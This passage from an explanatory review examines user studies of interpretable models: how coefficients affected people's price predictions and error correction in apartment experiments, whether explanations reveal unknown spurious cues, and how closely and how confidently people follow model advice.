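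People who saw the transparent two-feature model were much better at predicting its prices than everyone else. The test statistic reported for the first experiment implies a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. But people who saw all eight coefficients predicted prices less well than people who saw none, so a transparent model can be harder to predict than an opaque one if there is too much to read.

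To test whether people would catch a mistake, the researchers included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom and didn't adjust for the unusual combination, so its price was far too high. People who saw the coefficients could have seen this from them, but in three of the four experiments they corrected the price less than people who didn't see the coefficients. The gaps in the table are again estimates from the reported test statistics.

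| Experiment | How much less people with a clear model corrected the price |
|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 0.2 standard deviations |
| 2. Prices scaled down to typical US levels | 0.3 |
| 3. Participants gave their own price before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4. No warning about the apartment | 0.4 |
| 4. With a warning that the apartment was unusual | No significant difference |

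Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment. This fits the last row, where a short warning removed the gap, and the third row, where people had thought about the apartment before they saw the model. In the first two experiments, participants had also just guessed what price the model would predict. Those with the clear two-feature model guessed accurately, so they may have started from a figure that was too high, which could have made the model's mistake harder to correct.

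The coefficients can still help people find errors. The researchers designed the misleading apartments after noticing the large coefficient for bathrooms. Someone checking a model in advance for ways it could fail may benefit from details that only distract someone judging one case after another.

It also helps to know what kind of failure to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) examines models trained to rely on a planted cue, such as a mark that accompanies one class of image. In a user study, the researchers told only one of two groups of practitioners about possible cues. They conclude that explanations can expose a visible cue to practitioners who already know about it, but doubt that explanations are useful when nobody suspects the cue. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods can detect unknown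 cues, but its evidence is an automated comparison of explanations, not a test of whether people notice the cues.

For the loan network, an auditor who suspects that the landline stands in for age can look up the landline's score of 0.2 and investigate. An auditor without that suspicion would probably see a short bar at the bottom of the chart and ignore it.

### Trusting a model to the right degree

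The apartment experiments also measured how closely people followed the model. On ordinary apartments, the model's prices were more accurate than people's own estimates, so people would have done better to copy them. They didn't, and those who saw the clear two-feature model followed its prices no more closely than those who saw the eight-feature black box. On the unusual apartments, people followed the model too much. Everyone who saw a model's price gave a higher estimate than people who worked without one.

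In the third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured how much people changed their minds:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's estimate − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,200,000 and settles on $1,000,000 has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box.

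People's stated trust in a model can differ from how closely they follow it. In the first experiment, participants reported slightly more confidence in the clear two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they followed it no more closely. The difference in confidence disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices. Baer and colleagues found that people's ratings of the explanations were related to how well those people predicted the AI only when the maps were fully correct. With misleading maps, people who felt they understood the AI did not understand it any better than others did.

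The 2025 survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* reports that rule-based explanations often made non-experts more likely to accept a prediction, even when it was wrong. The good satisfaction ratings that rules receive could therefore reflect how persuasive they are.

### From six inputs to a large network

These studies used models with five to eight inputs, or a single curve, and the deepest tree had three successive splits. ECLAIRE's rule set for particle physics has 1,485 rules, and a typical circuit in Zhang's vision transformer has about 11,000 nodes. If eight coefficients are too many for people pricing an apartment, they are unlikely to be able to use explanations that large without help. The results for small models are probably closer to a best case.

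Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded a further 300 people, almost half of everyone they recruited, for failing questions about how to read the explanations. The accuracies for rules and weights therefore apply to people who had understood the instructions, and a bank can't select its customers this way.

Participants in these experiments worked under very different conditions from experts who study a large network. They had between about 12 minutes and an hour, and they couldn't run the model on cases of their own. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of their circuits, and could then predict which unfamiliar inputs would make the model fail. This is evidence that some people can use a circuit to anticipate errors, but Gao and colleagues had built the model and chosen the circuits themselves. A fairer test would give the same circuit to other experts, let a second group query the model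 without seeing the circuit, and count how many planted faults each group finds in a day.
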